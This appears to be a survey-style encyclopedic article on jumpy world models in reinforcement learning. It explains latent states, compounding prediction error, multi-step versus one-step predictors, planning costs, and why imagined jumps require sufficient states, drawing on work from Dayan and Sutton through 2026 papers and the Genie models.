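# Jumpy World Models: Predicting Many Steps Ahead in One Move, and the Latent States This Requires

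## World models, latent states and the idea of predicting in jumps

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given what an agent does in it. Such models come mostly from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by collecting reward. They let robots and game-playing programs simulate actions before taking them. A world model usually predicts one time step ahead, often a fraction of a second, and the program runs it repeatedly to look further. A jumpy world model predicts a state many steps ahead in a single evaluation. The name became common only in the last few years, but the idea goes back to the 1990s.

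### An agent and what it can observe

A robot vacuum cleaner that has to get from its charging dock to the kitchen is an agent, and the flat, the furniture and the cat are its environment. At each step, for example ten times a second, the cleaner receives a camera image (the observation), sends a command to its wheels (the action) and receives a number that measures success (the reward), such as the grams of dust it picked up. The policy is the rule that chooses an action based on the available information, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected sum of rewards.

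An environment is fully observable if each observation reveals everything about the present that affects the future. A flat is only partially observable to a robot cleaner with one camera. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, that an image of a door could come from many places, and each place may require a different action.

This matters because most of the mathematics assumes the Markov property, which means that the present state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state, and the earlier past adds no information. A photograph of a rolling ball lacks this property because it leaves out the ball's speed, and adding the speed roughly restores it. Murphy notes that including the entire past in the state always restores the property, but the state then grows with every step. A belief state is a compact alternative, a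 summary of all past observations that determines the probabilities of the possible current states. If the cleaner starts up in one of two identical corridors, its belief state gives each corridor a probability of one half until a red rug comes into view. An exact belief state is all an agent needs to act optimally, but computing one is infeasible in most realistic problems, so learned models approximate it.

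### The parts of a latent world model

A camera image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, and few of them matter for reaching the kitchen. A latent world model therefore works with a latent state $z_t$, a much shorter learned vector that stands for the condition of the world at time $t$. An encoder $E$ turns each observation $o_t$ into a vector. A transition model $P$ predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action $a_t$. When the next observation arrives, an update function $U$ corrects the prediction, and Murphy writes the whole cycle as

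$$z_{t+1} = U\big(P(z_t, a_t),\, E(o_{t+1})\big).$$

Some models add a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image. The decoder provides a training signal and lets people see what the model has predicted, but it also makes the model use capacity on irrelevant details such as wallpaper, so many designers leave it out. *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation* (2026) describes a predictor without a decoder, which is trained by comparing the predicted latent state with the encoder's output for the frame that actually followed.

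To predict more than one step ahead, the program feeds each predicted state back into the model as the next input, producing a rollout. The cleaner's model takes the state at the dock and the command "forward" and predicts the state a tenth of a second later. It then uses that prediction and the next command to predict the following state, and so on, with no camera images after the first. A one-minute trip to the kitchen takes 600 such predictions. Each later prediction starts from the previous one, including its errors, and the growth of error along the chain is called compounding error.

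### One step and one jump

Leaving out the actions for a moment, the two kinds of transition look almost the same on paper:

$$\text{one step: } p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t) \qquad\qquad \text{jump: } p(z_{t+k} \mid z_t)$$

Both are probability distributions, because one present can lead to several futures. If the latent states have the Markov property, the jump follows from the steps:

$$p(z_{t+k} \mid z_t) = \int p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t)\, p(z_{t+2} \mid z_{t+1}) \cdots p(z_{t+k} \mid z_{t+k-1})\; dz_{t+1} \cdots dz_{t+k-1}.$$

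The integral adds up every route from the first state to the last. A step-by-step model must go through those routes, or a sample of them, for each prediction. A jumpy model learns the left-hand side directly.

Consider a door that has a 0.9 probability of staying as it is in any given minute and a 0.1 probability of switching between open and closed. If it is open now, it will be open in two minutes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and in ten minutes with probability 0.55. A one-step model stores the 0.9 and calculates the 0.55 from it step by step, while a ten-minute jumpy model stores the 0.55 directly.

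A jump leaves out everything that happens between its start and end. The figure 0.55 doesn't show how often the door moved, and a prediction that the cleaner will be in the kitchen a minute from now need not include whether it hit a table leg or how much dust it collected on the way. Leaving out this information can make planning harder. In *Escaping the One-Step Trap*, Luo and Li (2026) have their model output the elapsed time and accumulated reward along with the state at the end of the jump.

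A one-step prediction depends on a single action, but a jump of $k$ steps spans $k$ actions, so the prediction means little without some assumption about how the agent behaves during the jump. The model may assume a fixed policy, or it may take as input either the full list of actions or an option, which is a way of behaving that runs for several steps and has a rule for when it stops ("follow the wall until there is a doorway").

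Planning often doesn't require predicting every intermediate step. *Temporal Difference Variational Auto-Encoder* (Gregor, Papamakarios and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of planning a trip abroad. Choosing a destination, buying the ticket and packing the suitcase happen months or days apart, and nobody plans the trip second by second. The paper also points out that what happens between two interesting moments is often either trivial, like a ball rolling straight, or complicated in ways that have no effect later on.

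### Four terms from training and planning

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. A reward that arrives $n$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^n$ times its full value. In Murphy's example with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. A second interpretation is more useful for jumps. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) treat $1-\gamma$ as the chance that an imaginary process halts at each step, so that it lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and ten steps a second, the average is two seconds. A cleaner with this discount factor would have almost no reason to head for a kitchen a minute away, because a reward there would count for $0.95^{600}$ of its full value, which is less than a trillionth.

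Bootstrapping means training a prediction on the model's own later prediction instead of waiting for the outcome. For example, a forecaster might adjust Monday's forecast for Saturday towards Tuesday's forecast for Saturday. The best-known version is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves the estimated value of a state towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state. TD learning can use incomplete experience, but errors in the later estimate carry over into the earlier one.

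In model predictive control, a planner searches over imagined action sequences, executes the first part of the best one, and plans again. The cleaner's program might simulate a hundred routes, drive the first half second of the best, and then plan again in case the cat has moved. Each candidate sequence fixes its actions in advance, whatever the sensors will show along the way, and this can lead the planner to a worse choice. In a small example from Murphy, every fixed plan through a random fork is worth 15 on average and the safe route is worth 20, so the planner takes the safe route. An agent that planned to observe the outcome of the fork before choosing its next action could have got 30 every time.

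The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution $q$ lies from another, $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log_2 \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

If $q$ gives rain a 90% chance and $p$ gives it 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. With the roles swapped it is 0.74 bits, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the two agree exactly. Dreamer, a family of world-model agents, trains its transition model by reducing the divergence between the latent state inferred with the newest image and the one predicted without it.

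### From successor representations to jumpy world models

The phrase "world models" was already in the title of a paper by Sutton and Pinette (1985), *The Learning of World Models By Connectionist Networks*. The ancestor of today's long jumps came eight years later, when Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation. For every pair of states it records how many visits to the second an agent can expect after starting from the first, with later visits discounted:

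$$M(s, \tilde{s}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}[s_{t+1} = \tilde{s}] \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Dayan's concern was generalization. Two states deserve similar representations if similar things follow them, even if they look nothing alike, and TD learning can find such representations. There is a practical benefit too. Multiply each expected visit by the reward at that state, add up, and the result is the value of $s$, so a new reward function requires no new predictions about the world. The original form needs a finite list of states and holds only for one policy. (The successor measure, its probabilistic relative, copes with continuous states.)

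Sutton (1995), in *TD Models*, then developed the theory of models that mix several time scales, with TD algorithms for learning them and two small experiments. That paper kept the agent's behaviour fixed, but the options framework of Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) let the agent choose among ways of behaving that last for different lengths of time. In their example, also a journey, the decision to travel includes the decision to take a taxi, which includes a phone call, which includes dialling each digit and, at the lowest level, the muscle contractions that lift the receiver. They trace the general ambition to the symbolic planners of the early 1970s. This line of work, which *Temporal-Difference Networks* later grouped together, was new in learning the models by TD methods.

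Deep learning introduced the latent state. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's "World Models" learned a compact state from images. PlaNet, which plans by model predictive control, and then Dreamer, which trains its policy on imagined rollouts, built on the same approach. All three predict one step at a time. A few groups also tried predicting in jumps in 2018, and Gregor and colleagues criticized each attempt. They objected that one model jumped a fixed distance and discarded the observations it skipped. Two others chose whichever future frame was easiest to predict, but they predicted the frame itself, which can't serve as the starting point for another jump when a frame does not show the whole situation. Gregor and colleagues' own model, TD-VAE, makes "jumpy" predictions between latent states.

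The term "jumpy" came into use gradually. *Leveraging Jumpy Models for Planning and Fast Learning in Robotic Domains* (2023) uses it in its title. Murphy applies "jumpy model" to a 2022 method by Shantanu Thakoor and colleagues that strings together whole policies instead of single actions, and Farebrother and colleagues credit Murphy with the full phrase "jumpy world models". Jumpy prediction remains a minority approach. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), many widely used systems still predict only one or a few steps at a time and rely on rollouts for long-range behaviour.

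### Sutton's case against one-step models

Luo and Li observe that people cross a building one doorway at a time, while a planner with a one-step model, limited to eight evaluations per candidate plan, can look only eight elementary actions ahead. With jumps of up to 32 steps, the same eight evaluations reach up to 256 steps ahead. They call the one-step planner's limit the "one-step trap" and credit the phrase to the 1999 options paper, but the sharpest statement of the problem is Richard Sutton's short note "The One-Step Trap", published in July 2024.

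Sutton defines the trap as the belief that an agent can learn only one-step predictions and generate all longer ones by iterating them. Sutton grants that perfect one-step predictions would yield perfect long ones, but points out that learned predictions are never perfect and their errors compound. Iterating can also require too much computation. When the world or the policy is random, the future branches into many possible paths, and the work of following them all grows exponentially with the length of the prediction. Sutton proposes learning long predictions directly, through options and through general value functions, which predict the discounted sum of any chosen signal, just as an ordinary value function does for reward.

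The argument about computation is weaker than it looks, because a program can sample a few hundred rollouts and average them instead of following every branch. The precision of that average depends on the number of rollouts and how widely their outcomes vary, not on the number of branches. But each rollout still requires one evaluation per step, so the computation grows with the rollout's length.

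One-step models have also done well, which complicates the case for jumpy ones. DreamerV3, whose model predicts one step at a time, was the first program to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* without human demonstrations, according to Murphy. But Dreamer also learns, by bootstrapping, a value function that estimates all the reward beyond the end of the imagined rollout. The system's longest prediction is therefore made directly, much as Sutton recommends. That prediction covers only reward, so a planner cannot use it to work out where the cleaner will be in a minute.

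## Stepping and jumping compared: error, data and computation

A jumpy model needs fewer predictions than a step-by-step model to cover the same span of time, but each one is harder to learn. Which model is more accurate depends first on how fast a small error grows along a rollout, and a short calculation gives the worst case.

### How errors grow along a rollout

Suppose the environment moves from state $s$ to state $f(s)$ in one step, while the model predicts $\hat f(s)$. The notation omits actions because the planner has already chosen them. Let $e$ be the model's largest possible one-step error from a correct starting state. Let $L$ be the model's sensitivity, or Lipschitz constant. If two starting states are a distance $d$ apart, the model's predictions from them are at most $L \times d$ apart.

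Write $d_h$ for the distance between the predicted and the true state after $h$ steps. The next step stretches this distance by a factor of at most $L$ and adds a new error of at most $e$:

$$d_{h+1} \le L\,d_h + e.$$

The rollout begins at the true state, so $d_0 = 0$. The error is then at most $e$ after one step, $e + Le$ after two and $e + Le + L^2e$ after three. After $H$ steps it is at most

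$$d_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $eH$ if $L = 1$.

With $e = 0.01$ and $H = 50$, the bound is about 11.6 when $L = 1.1$, more than a thousand times the single-step error. It is 0.5 when $L = 1$ and about 0.1 when $L = 0.9$. In the last case it stays below $e/(1-L) = 0.1$ however long the rollout becomes, because old errors shrink about as fast as new ones are added.

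Sensitivity is low for a marble in a bowl, which ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. It is high for a robot cleaner at a doorway, where a one-centimetre difference in starting position may determine whether it enters the kitchen or hits the door frame.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the bound also holds for random environments. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The KL divergence would not work here. If the environment pushes the cleaner 10 centimetres left or right at random and the model predicts 11, the KL divergence is infinite, while the Wasserstein distance is 1 centimetre.

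In their proof, $L$ can be the sensitivity of the model or of the environment, whichever is smaller. The bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so no general formula of this kind can improve on it. For most environments, though, it overestimates the error, because it assumes that every step is as sensitive as the most sensitive one and that errors never cancel.

### Fifty steps or five jumps

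The same argument works for jumps. If one step stretches differences by at most $L = 1.1$, ten steps stretch them by at most $1.1^{10} \approx 2.59$. Let $E$ be the largest error of a ten-step jump. After five jumps the error is at most

$$E\,\frac{L^{50} - 1}{L^{10} - 1} \approx 73\,E.$$

This is lower than the 11.6 of the fifty-step rollout only if $E$ is below about 0.16, the error that ten single steps accumulate, $e(L^{10}-1)/(L-1)$. A jump's error can therefore be about 16 times that of a single step before the jump loses its advantage. At $L = 0.9$ the limit on $E$ falls to 0.065.

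Jumping cannot remove the environment's sensitivity to small errors. If the cleaner's position is wrong by 0.001 at the start, that error can grow by a factor of $1.1^{50} \approx 117$ whether the model takes fifty steps or five jumps. A jump does avoid adding the model's own error at every step. Jumping helps only if a learner can predict ten steps ahead directly with less error than ten single predictions would accumulate, which depends on the data and the task.

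### What drives compounding in practice

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how errors grow in trained neural networks. Their main test used an artificial linear system with three state variables and one input. The eigenvalue $\rho$ alone determined the system's stability. Disturbances die out in the long run if $\rho$ is below 1 and grow without limit if it is above 1. They drew the other coefficients at random, trained one-step networks on 100 trajectories and tested them on a separate set.

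Stability turned out to matter most. As $\rho$ approached 1 the predictions deteriorated quickly, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot. In clearly stable systems the error rose over a short stretch and then levelled off, as the bound for $L < 1$ would suggest. (The two numbers aren't the same, because $\rho$ describes growth in the long run and $L$ the worst growth in one step.)

An error curve that levels off does not necessarily mean the predictions are good. On this linear system, a predictor that always output zero did about as well as the neural network over long horizons. The state of a stable system stays near zero, so even a useless prediction can't be far off. Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the error levels off only when the predictions are already useless for control.

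Other factors had less effect on how fast the error grew. More noise made the predictions worse overall but didn't make the error grow faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 also made little difference to this growth once the researchers limited the size of the coefficients. The ranking of different types of model varied across three simulated robot tasks.

One test on real data comes close to comparing steps with jumps. It used models trained on flights of a 27-gram quadrotor at two control frequencies. At the lower frequency each step covers more time, so the same number of steps reaches further ahead, yet the predictions were clearly more accurate. A plausible reason is that a drone barely moves in a very short step, and sensor noise can hide that small movement. However, the test doesn't isolate step length, because a drone that receives commands less often also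 flies differently.

### A model that takes the whole action sequence

Three years earlier, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, had tried to avoid compounding altogether. They pointed out that a one-step model receives "fake" inputs during a rollout, meaning predicted states that could never occur in the environment and that its training data didn't include. Their model, M³, consists of $H$ separate functions:

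$$\hat T_h(s, a_1, \dots, a_h), \qquad h = 1, \dots, H.$$

The function $\hat T_3$, for example, takes the starting state and three actions and predicts the state after the third action. Every prediction starts from the same real state. If a policy chooses the actions along the way, it bases each choice on the predicted intermediate states, but the program never feeds those states back into the model.

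For deterministic environments, Asadi and colleagues derived bounds on the error in the predicted sum of rewards. An early error in a one-step rollout affects all later rewards, so it counts many times, while each error in M³ counts once. With a horizon of 8 and equal errors at every distance, the weights on these errors add up to 28 for the one-step model and 7 for M³.

*Jumpy World Models* argues that the error of a direct prediction grows only slowly with distance, but its calculation assumes the same training error at every distance. This assumption is the weak point, because a network of a given size may fit one step of a bouncing ball much better than eight.

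The experiments used three standard control tasks from OpenAI Gym: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft. In the first set, the models generated five imagined rollouts of up to eight steps at a time to train a value function. Across 100 runs per task, M³ matched or beat the one-step model, and it predicted more accurately further ahead. It also beat the one-step model when the agent used the model to choose its actions. These tasks have few state variables, and the authors left image-based environments to later work.

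When a policy chooses each action, the only benefit of M³ is accuracy. It does not save computation, because an eight-step rollout still takes eight evaluations, one for each function. Training takes eight times as much computation, although the total running time in the experiments was less than double.

### When the state is fully observed, stepping needs less data

The results so far leave open how much data each kind of model needs. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, answered this for linear systems, where they could calculate the errors exactly. Their system is

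$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + B_w w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + D_v v_t,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action, $y$ the observation, and $w$ and $v$ are random noise. The system is stable. A learner receives one recording of $N$ steps with random actions and must predict the next $H$ observations from the current observation and the coming actions. It cannot use earlier observations.

Somalwar and colleagues compared three kinds of predictor:

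- A one-step predictor fits $y_{t+1} \approx G_y y_t + G_u u_t$ by least squares, and the program applies this rule $H$ times.
- A direct multi-step predictor fits separate coefficients for each of the $H$ distances and never uses its own output as input.
- An intermediate predictor has the form of a one-step rule, but training chooses $G_y$ and $G_u$ to minimize the error of the whole $H$-step rollout.

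For a system with two state variables, one action and $H = 5$, the one-step and intermediate predictors have 6 coefficients to learn and the direct predictor has 70.

If the observation contains the full state without noise, all three predictors approach the correct answer as the data grows, and the avoidable part of their squared error falls in proportion to $1/N$. But with plenty of data, the one-step predictor always has the lowest or joint-lowest error, followed by the intermediate predictor and then the direct one.

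The simplest case makes the reason clear. Suppose the state is a single number that follows $x_{t+1} = a x_t + w_t$, and the task is to predict two steps ahead. The correct prediction is $a^2 x_t$. A one-step learner estimates $a$ and squares it, while a direct learner estimates $a^2$ from pairs of states two steps apart. In units of the noise variance divided by $N$, the paper's formulas give an avoidable squared error of

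$$4a^2 \ \text{(one-step)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 + 3a^2 \ \text{(direct)}.$$

At $a = 0.5$, the values are 1 for the one-step learner and 1.75 for the direct learner. At $a = 0.1$, they are 0.04 and 1.03, and they become equal as $a$ approaches 1. The direct learner has noisier training targets because two rounds of noise separate the states in each pair. It also does not use the constraint that the two-step coefficient must be the square of the one-step coefficient.

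The intermediate predictor uses that fact but still trains on the noisier targets, so it comes second. Actions widen the gap between stepping and direct prediction because the error they contribute is $H$ times larger for the direct predictor. In simulations with 2,500 datasets per setting and up to 3,000 time steps per dataset, the errors converged to the calculated values.

Errors do compound in these rollouts. They just do less damage than the attempt to learn 70 coefficients from the same recording.

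### When it is not, direct prediction has less bias

The order reverses when the observation leaves out part of the state or contains sensor noise. The predictors then treat an incomplete observation as the full state, so some error, called bias, remains even with unlimited data. Somalwar and colleagues proved that this bias is never larger for the direct predictor than for the intermediate one, and never larger for the intermediate predictor than for the one-step predictor.

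The proof assumes unlimited data. The direct predictor then learns the best coefficients for every distance, and the intermediate predictor learns the best ones that a repeated one-step rule can produce. The one-step predictor also repeats a rule, but it is trained to use the rule that works best one step ahead, which may work poorly ten steps ahead.

One of their examples has a visible variable $p$ and a hidden variable $q$ that pushes it:

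$$p_{t+1} = 0.9\,p_t + q_t + \text{noise}, \qquad q_{t+1} = 0.9\,q_t + \text{noise}.$$

The learner observes only $p$, with sensor noise. A high $p$ usually comes with a positive $q$, which will push $p$ up in the next step, so the best one-step prediction is about 0.99 times the current observation. Repeating that rule 20 times gives 0.80 times the observation. But the push from $q$ fades, and the best direct prediction 20 steps ahead is only 0.37 times the observation. The repeated rule's prediction is more than twice that size, and more data would not correct this, because the rule is already the best one for a single step.

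The choice of predictor can determine whether a controller works. In one simulation, the researchers used each predictor for model predictive control of a partially observed system, with a horizon of 20 steps, and only the controller using the direct predictor kept the system stable. When the system was fully observed, the one-step predictor needed less data than the intermediate one to achieve good control. The direct predictor also gave better control than the intermediate one, even though its predictions were worse, so prediction error alone doesn't determine how well a controller performs.

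The same two orderings appeared in a small nonlinear system, tested with horizons from 5 to 25 steps and 300 observations per dataset. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the paper gives no proof for nonlinear systems.

The result for partial observation counts less against step-by-step world models that have memory. The one-step predictor in the study has none, while the latent state of a model like Dreamer collects information from earlier images. If that state is sufficient, meaning that it predicts the future as well as the whole past would, the problem is fully observed again and the argument for stepping applies. A learned state usually falls between these two cases, and the choice between stepping and jumping then depends on how much information the state leaves out and how much data is available.

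### The number of action sequences

A jumpy model that takes a list of actions as input also has many more possible inputs to learn. If the cleaner has four commands, a one-step model has to learn what each of the four does in a given state. For a ten-step jump, there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of commands. An hour of driving at ten steps a second contains fewer than 36,000 sequences of that length, even counting overlapping ones, so the model has to estimate the effects of almost all possible sequences from similar ones in the data.

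Some action sequences are easy to group because they have much the same effect. For example, ten steering commands that alternate between left and right lead to a similar result whether they start with left or right. Near a doorway, however, changing one command can greatly change the outcome. Designers can reduce the problem by replacing the sequence with a macro-action, a short code for the whole sequence, or by fixing a policy for the duration of the jump. Both methods limit the behaviour the planner can consider.

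A planner may also need the positions that a jump skips. M³ can predict them because it has a function for every distance, but checking every step of a ten-step jump takes ten evaluations, as many as a one-step model needs to cover the same distance.

### Model evaluations per plan

The computational advantage of jumping depends on how the planner searches. A common method is to score a random sample of candidate plans. Farebrother and colleagues drew 256 candidates in their maze tasks and 1,024 in tasks with a robot arm, and their jumpy planner clearly beat a one-step planner on long tasks. To score 256 plans that each cover 50 steps, a one-step model needs 12,800 evaluations and a model with ten-step jumps needs 1,280.

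Jumping can also reduce the waiting time. A graphics processor can score all the candidates at once, but the steps within each one have to run in order. The one-step model therefore needs 50 rounds of computation, while the jumpy model needs five.

Jumping helps much less in an exhaustive search. With four actions and a depth of eight, there are 65,536 complete sequences, and a model with eight-step jumps needs one evaluation for each. A one-step model needs 87,380 evaluations, only a third more, because plans that begin alike share their first steps in the search tree.

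| Search | One-step model | Jumpy model |
|---|---:|---:|
| 256 candidates, 50 steps ahead | 12,800 | 1,280 (jumps of 10) |
| All sequences of 8 steps, 4 actions | 87,380 | 65,536 (jumps of 8) |
| One 8-step rollout in which a policy picks each action | 8 | 8 (M³) |

These counts don't reflect how much computation each evaluation takes. A model that must represent many possible futures may need several passes through its network for each prediction. Farebrother and colleagues' model, for example, produces a sample by solving a differential equation numerically. They used the same network design for their one-step baseline, which keeps their comparison fair. But stepping would have a smaller computational disadvantage for a planner with a small, fast one-step network.

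### Short rollouts with a value function

A step-by-step agent can keep its rollouts short if, like Dreamer, it uses a value function to estimate the later reward. With $e = 0.01$ and $L = 1.1$, the error bound after 8 steps is 0.11, about a hundredth of the bound after 50 steps. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari games with a learned model, also searches only a limited number of moves ahead and uses a learned value function to score the positions it reaches.

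Asadi and colleagues found that an agent using a model to choose actions also needed a value function, because without one it considered only the immediate effects. In the spacecraft task, adding the model to a value function helped most in the middle of training, because the model learned faster than the value function. It helped little at first, when both were poor, and little at the end, when the value function was good enough by itself. A longer or more accurate rollout would therefore make little difference to an agent that has already practised one task for a long time.

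Discounting also somewhat reduces the effect of model errors, because later mistakes affect rewards that carry less weight. In the value bound that Asadi and colleagues derived in 2018, the product $\gamma L$ determines how much the errors build up. But discounting doesn't always outweigh the growth in error. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 1.1$, the product is 1.045, so the bound on the discounted error still increases with every step.

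Short horizons were already standard practice before these agents became widespread. Lambert and colleagues report that most work on model predictive control used horizons of 20 to 30 steps, and that a well-known method, model-based policy optimization, kept its rollouts short to avoid compounding errors. They object that short horizons give up much of what a learned model could offer. A value function is also specific to one reward function. If the cleaner's owner wants it to fetch a toy instead of collecting dust, the old value function is of little use, and the planner has to rely on the model until the agent has learned a new value function.

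### How long today's rollouts stay coherent

The most prominent step-by-step world models of 2025 and 2026 are those in Google DeepMind's Genie series, which generate a video world while a user moves through it. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reports that Genie 2 could in theory run for up to 60 seconds but often went wrong much earlier, and that DeepMind said Genie 3 could run for several minutes. Genie 3 runs at 24 frames per second, according to NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, the abstract of a conference keynote. Two minutes at that rate is 2,880 frames, far beyond the horizons in the control experiments above.

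DeepMind released Genie 4 in October 2026. gen-ai.news' *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026) reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. This conflicts with DeepMind's figure of "several minutes" for Genie 3. The two minutes are probably a limit on session length, since gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) describes them as the maximum duration of an experience.

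These results show that errors needn't ruin a long rollout within seconds, but it's still unclear whether plain one-step prediction is enough, because Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* credits other Gemini models with helping to keep the simulation coherent. Some drift also remains. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, Google acknowledges that objects and visual details change over time.

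Coherence is also an easier target than accuracy. An invented castle only has to look the same when the user comes back to it, but a cleaner's model has to predict where the actual table will be. A rollout can stay coherent for two minutes and still put the table in the wrong place.

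## Why a state must carry information about the future

A planner that covers 50 steps in five jumps must start the second jump where the first ended. The jumps are imagined, so no sensor readings arrive along the way, and the model doesn't predict the observations it skips. The output of the first jump must therefore contain all the information the second needs. This is why Gregor and colleagues object to models that jump from frame to frame.

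### A digit that loses its direction

Suppose a set of videos shows digits sliding sideways at one pixel per step. Half the digits move left and half move right, and the picture is wide enough that its edges don't matter. In one video, the digit is at column 10 and moving right. A model that has seen the last few frames jumps four steps ahead and correctly predicts a frame with the digit at column 14.

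The program now passes only that frame to the next jump. The frame shows where the digit is but not which way it is going, so the model has to pick a direction at random, and the digit lands at column 10 or column 18 with equal probability. The same thing happens at every later jump. After four more jumps the predicted column is

$$14 + 4\,(\pm 1 \pm 1 \pm 1 \pm 1),$$

which has a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 8. The true column is 30. Only one rollout in 16 gets there, while six in 16 end at column 14, where the digit was 16 steps earlier. A network that outputs a single best guess for the column does no better. The average of 10 and 18 is 14, so its digit simply stops.

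More training data would not help, because equal odds are the correct prediction from a single frame. This failure therefore differs from compounding error, which comes from imperfect predictions. Passing on the direction along with the column fixes it and takes only one extra bit. The rollout then goes from (10, right) to (14, right) and reaches (30, right) after five jumps.

### When jumps compose

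Write $h_t$ for everything the agent has observed up to time $t$. The rules of probability always allow a prediction to go through an intermediate frame:

$$p(x_{t+2k} \mid h_t) = \int p(x_{t+2k} \mid x_{t+k}, h_t)\; p(x_{t+k} \mid h_t)\; dx_{t+k}.$$

A program that passes on only the frame replaces the first factor with $p(x_{t+2k} \mid x_{t+k})$. In the digit example, this lowers the probability of column 18 from 1 to 1/2.

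With Markov latent states, dropping the history changes nothing, and jumps combine just as single steps do:

$$p(z_{t+2k} \mid z_t) = \int p(z_{t+2k} \mid z_{t+k})\; p(z_{t+k} \mid z_t)\; dz_{t+k}.$$

This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. It holds for jumps of any length and for chains of any number of jumps.

For a state $s_t$ computed from the history, sufficiency means that

$$p(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \dots \mid h_t) = p(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \dots \mid s_t).$$

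If the agent acts, both sides also depend on its coming actions.

The definition covers the whole future, but a learner can satisfy it by meeting two conditions that reach only one step ahead. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) prove this for transformers, the networks behind most language models, in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. The state must give the correct probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one), and the state together with that token must determine the next state. A program could then predict a token, update the state and repeat until the text ends, so the first state must already contain all the information the past provides about the rest of the text.

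Ordinary next-token training does not force a transformer to collect the relevant information in its current state, because the model can predict correctly by looking up earlier tokens as needed.

A model trained only on jumps of exactly four steps needs a state that is sufficient to predict every fourth observation, but that state may contain little information about the observations in between. For example, if a lamp flashes every fourth step and is dark now, it will be dark after every jump, so the state only has to record "dark". To predict the next flash, the model would also need the state to record how long ago the last one was.

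### Three ways to rescue a frame model

A one-step model also loses the digit's direction if it passes on only the latest frame. It can avoid this by passing on the last two or four frames, all of which it has predicted, a technique known in reinforcement learning as frame stacking. A model that jumps cannot do this because it has not predicted the neighbouring frames.

The designer could have the model predict two adjacent frames at each landing point. This works for the digit, because any two adjacent frames show its direction. It fails if the relevant event happened longer ago. If the cleaner passes a closed kitchen door and a jump lands it in front of a blank wall, two frames of the wall include no information about the door.

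The program could also keep the entire history and add each predicted frame to it. This is an exception to the claim that frame models don't chain, because the intermediate-frame formula above is exact as long as $h_t$ stays in it. For example, a digit at column 10 and then at column 14 is clearly moving right. However, the model must train on histories with gaps like those its own jumps create, and the history grows with every jump. If a recurrent network compresses that history into a fixed-size memory, the memory becomes the state and has to be sufficient. The program can therefore predict frames, but it must pass on more than the latest one.

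### States made of predictions

A state can consist of predictions about future observations instead of a description of hidden causes. The digit's columns at the next two steps, for example 15 and 16, reveal both its position and its direction. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002) turned this idea into a general theory in *Predictive Representations of State*. They define a test as a sequence of actions and observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a list of such predictions that is enough to calculate the prediction for every other test.

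Their example has a row of five squares and two actions. "Float" moves the agent one square left or right at random, and at either end of the row a move off the edge leaves it in place. "Reset" takes it to the rightmost square. The agent observes a 1 only when it resets while already on that square, and a 0 otherwise. The chance of a 1 therefore depends on how often the agent has floated since its last reset:

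| Floats since the last reset | Chance of a 1 if it resets now | Chance of a 1 if it floats once, then resets |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

The probabilities keep falling towards 0.2. No fixed number of recent observations is sufficient, because a ten-step memory, for example, is the same after ten floats in a row as after twelve. But no two rows of the table contain the same pair of predictions, so the pair identifies the number of floats and therefore the probabilities of all future observations.

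The table also shows why predicting one step ahead can leave a state incomplete. The chance of a 1 on the next reset is 0.5 after either one float or two. A state that predicts only the next observation can treat the two situations as the same, and then it will be wrong about what happens after another float.

Part of the state update is easy because, after a float, the old second prediction becomes the new first one. The new second prediction depends nonlinearly on the old pair, so Littman and colleagues restricted their main result to representations in which every prediction is a weighted sum of those in the state. They proved that if a model with $n$ hidden states can describe the environment, no more than $n$ tests are needed. For the five squares, their procedure finds five tests.

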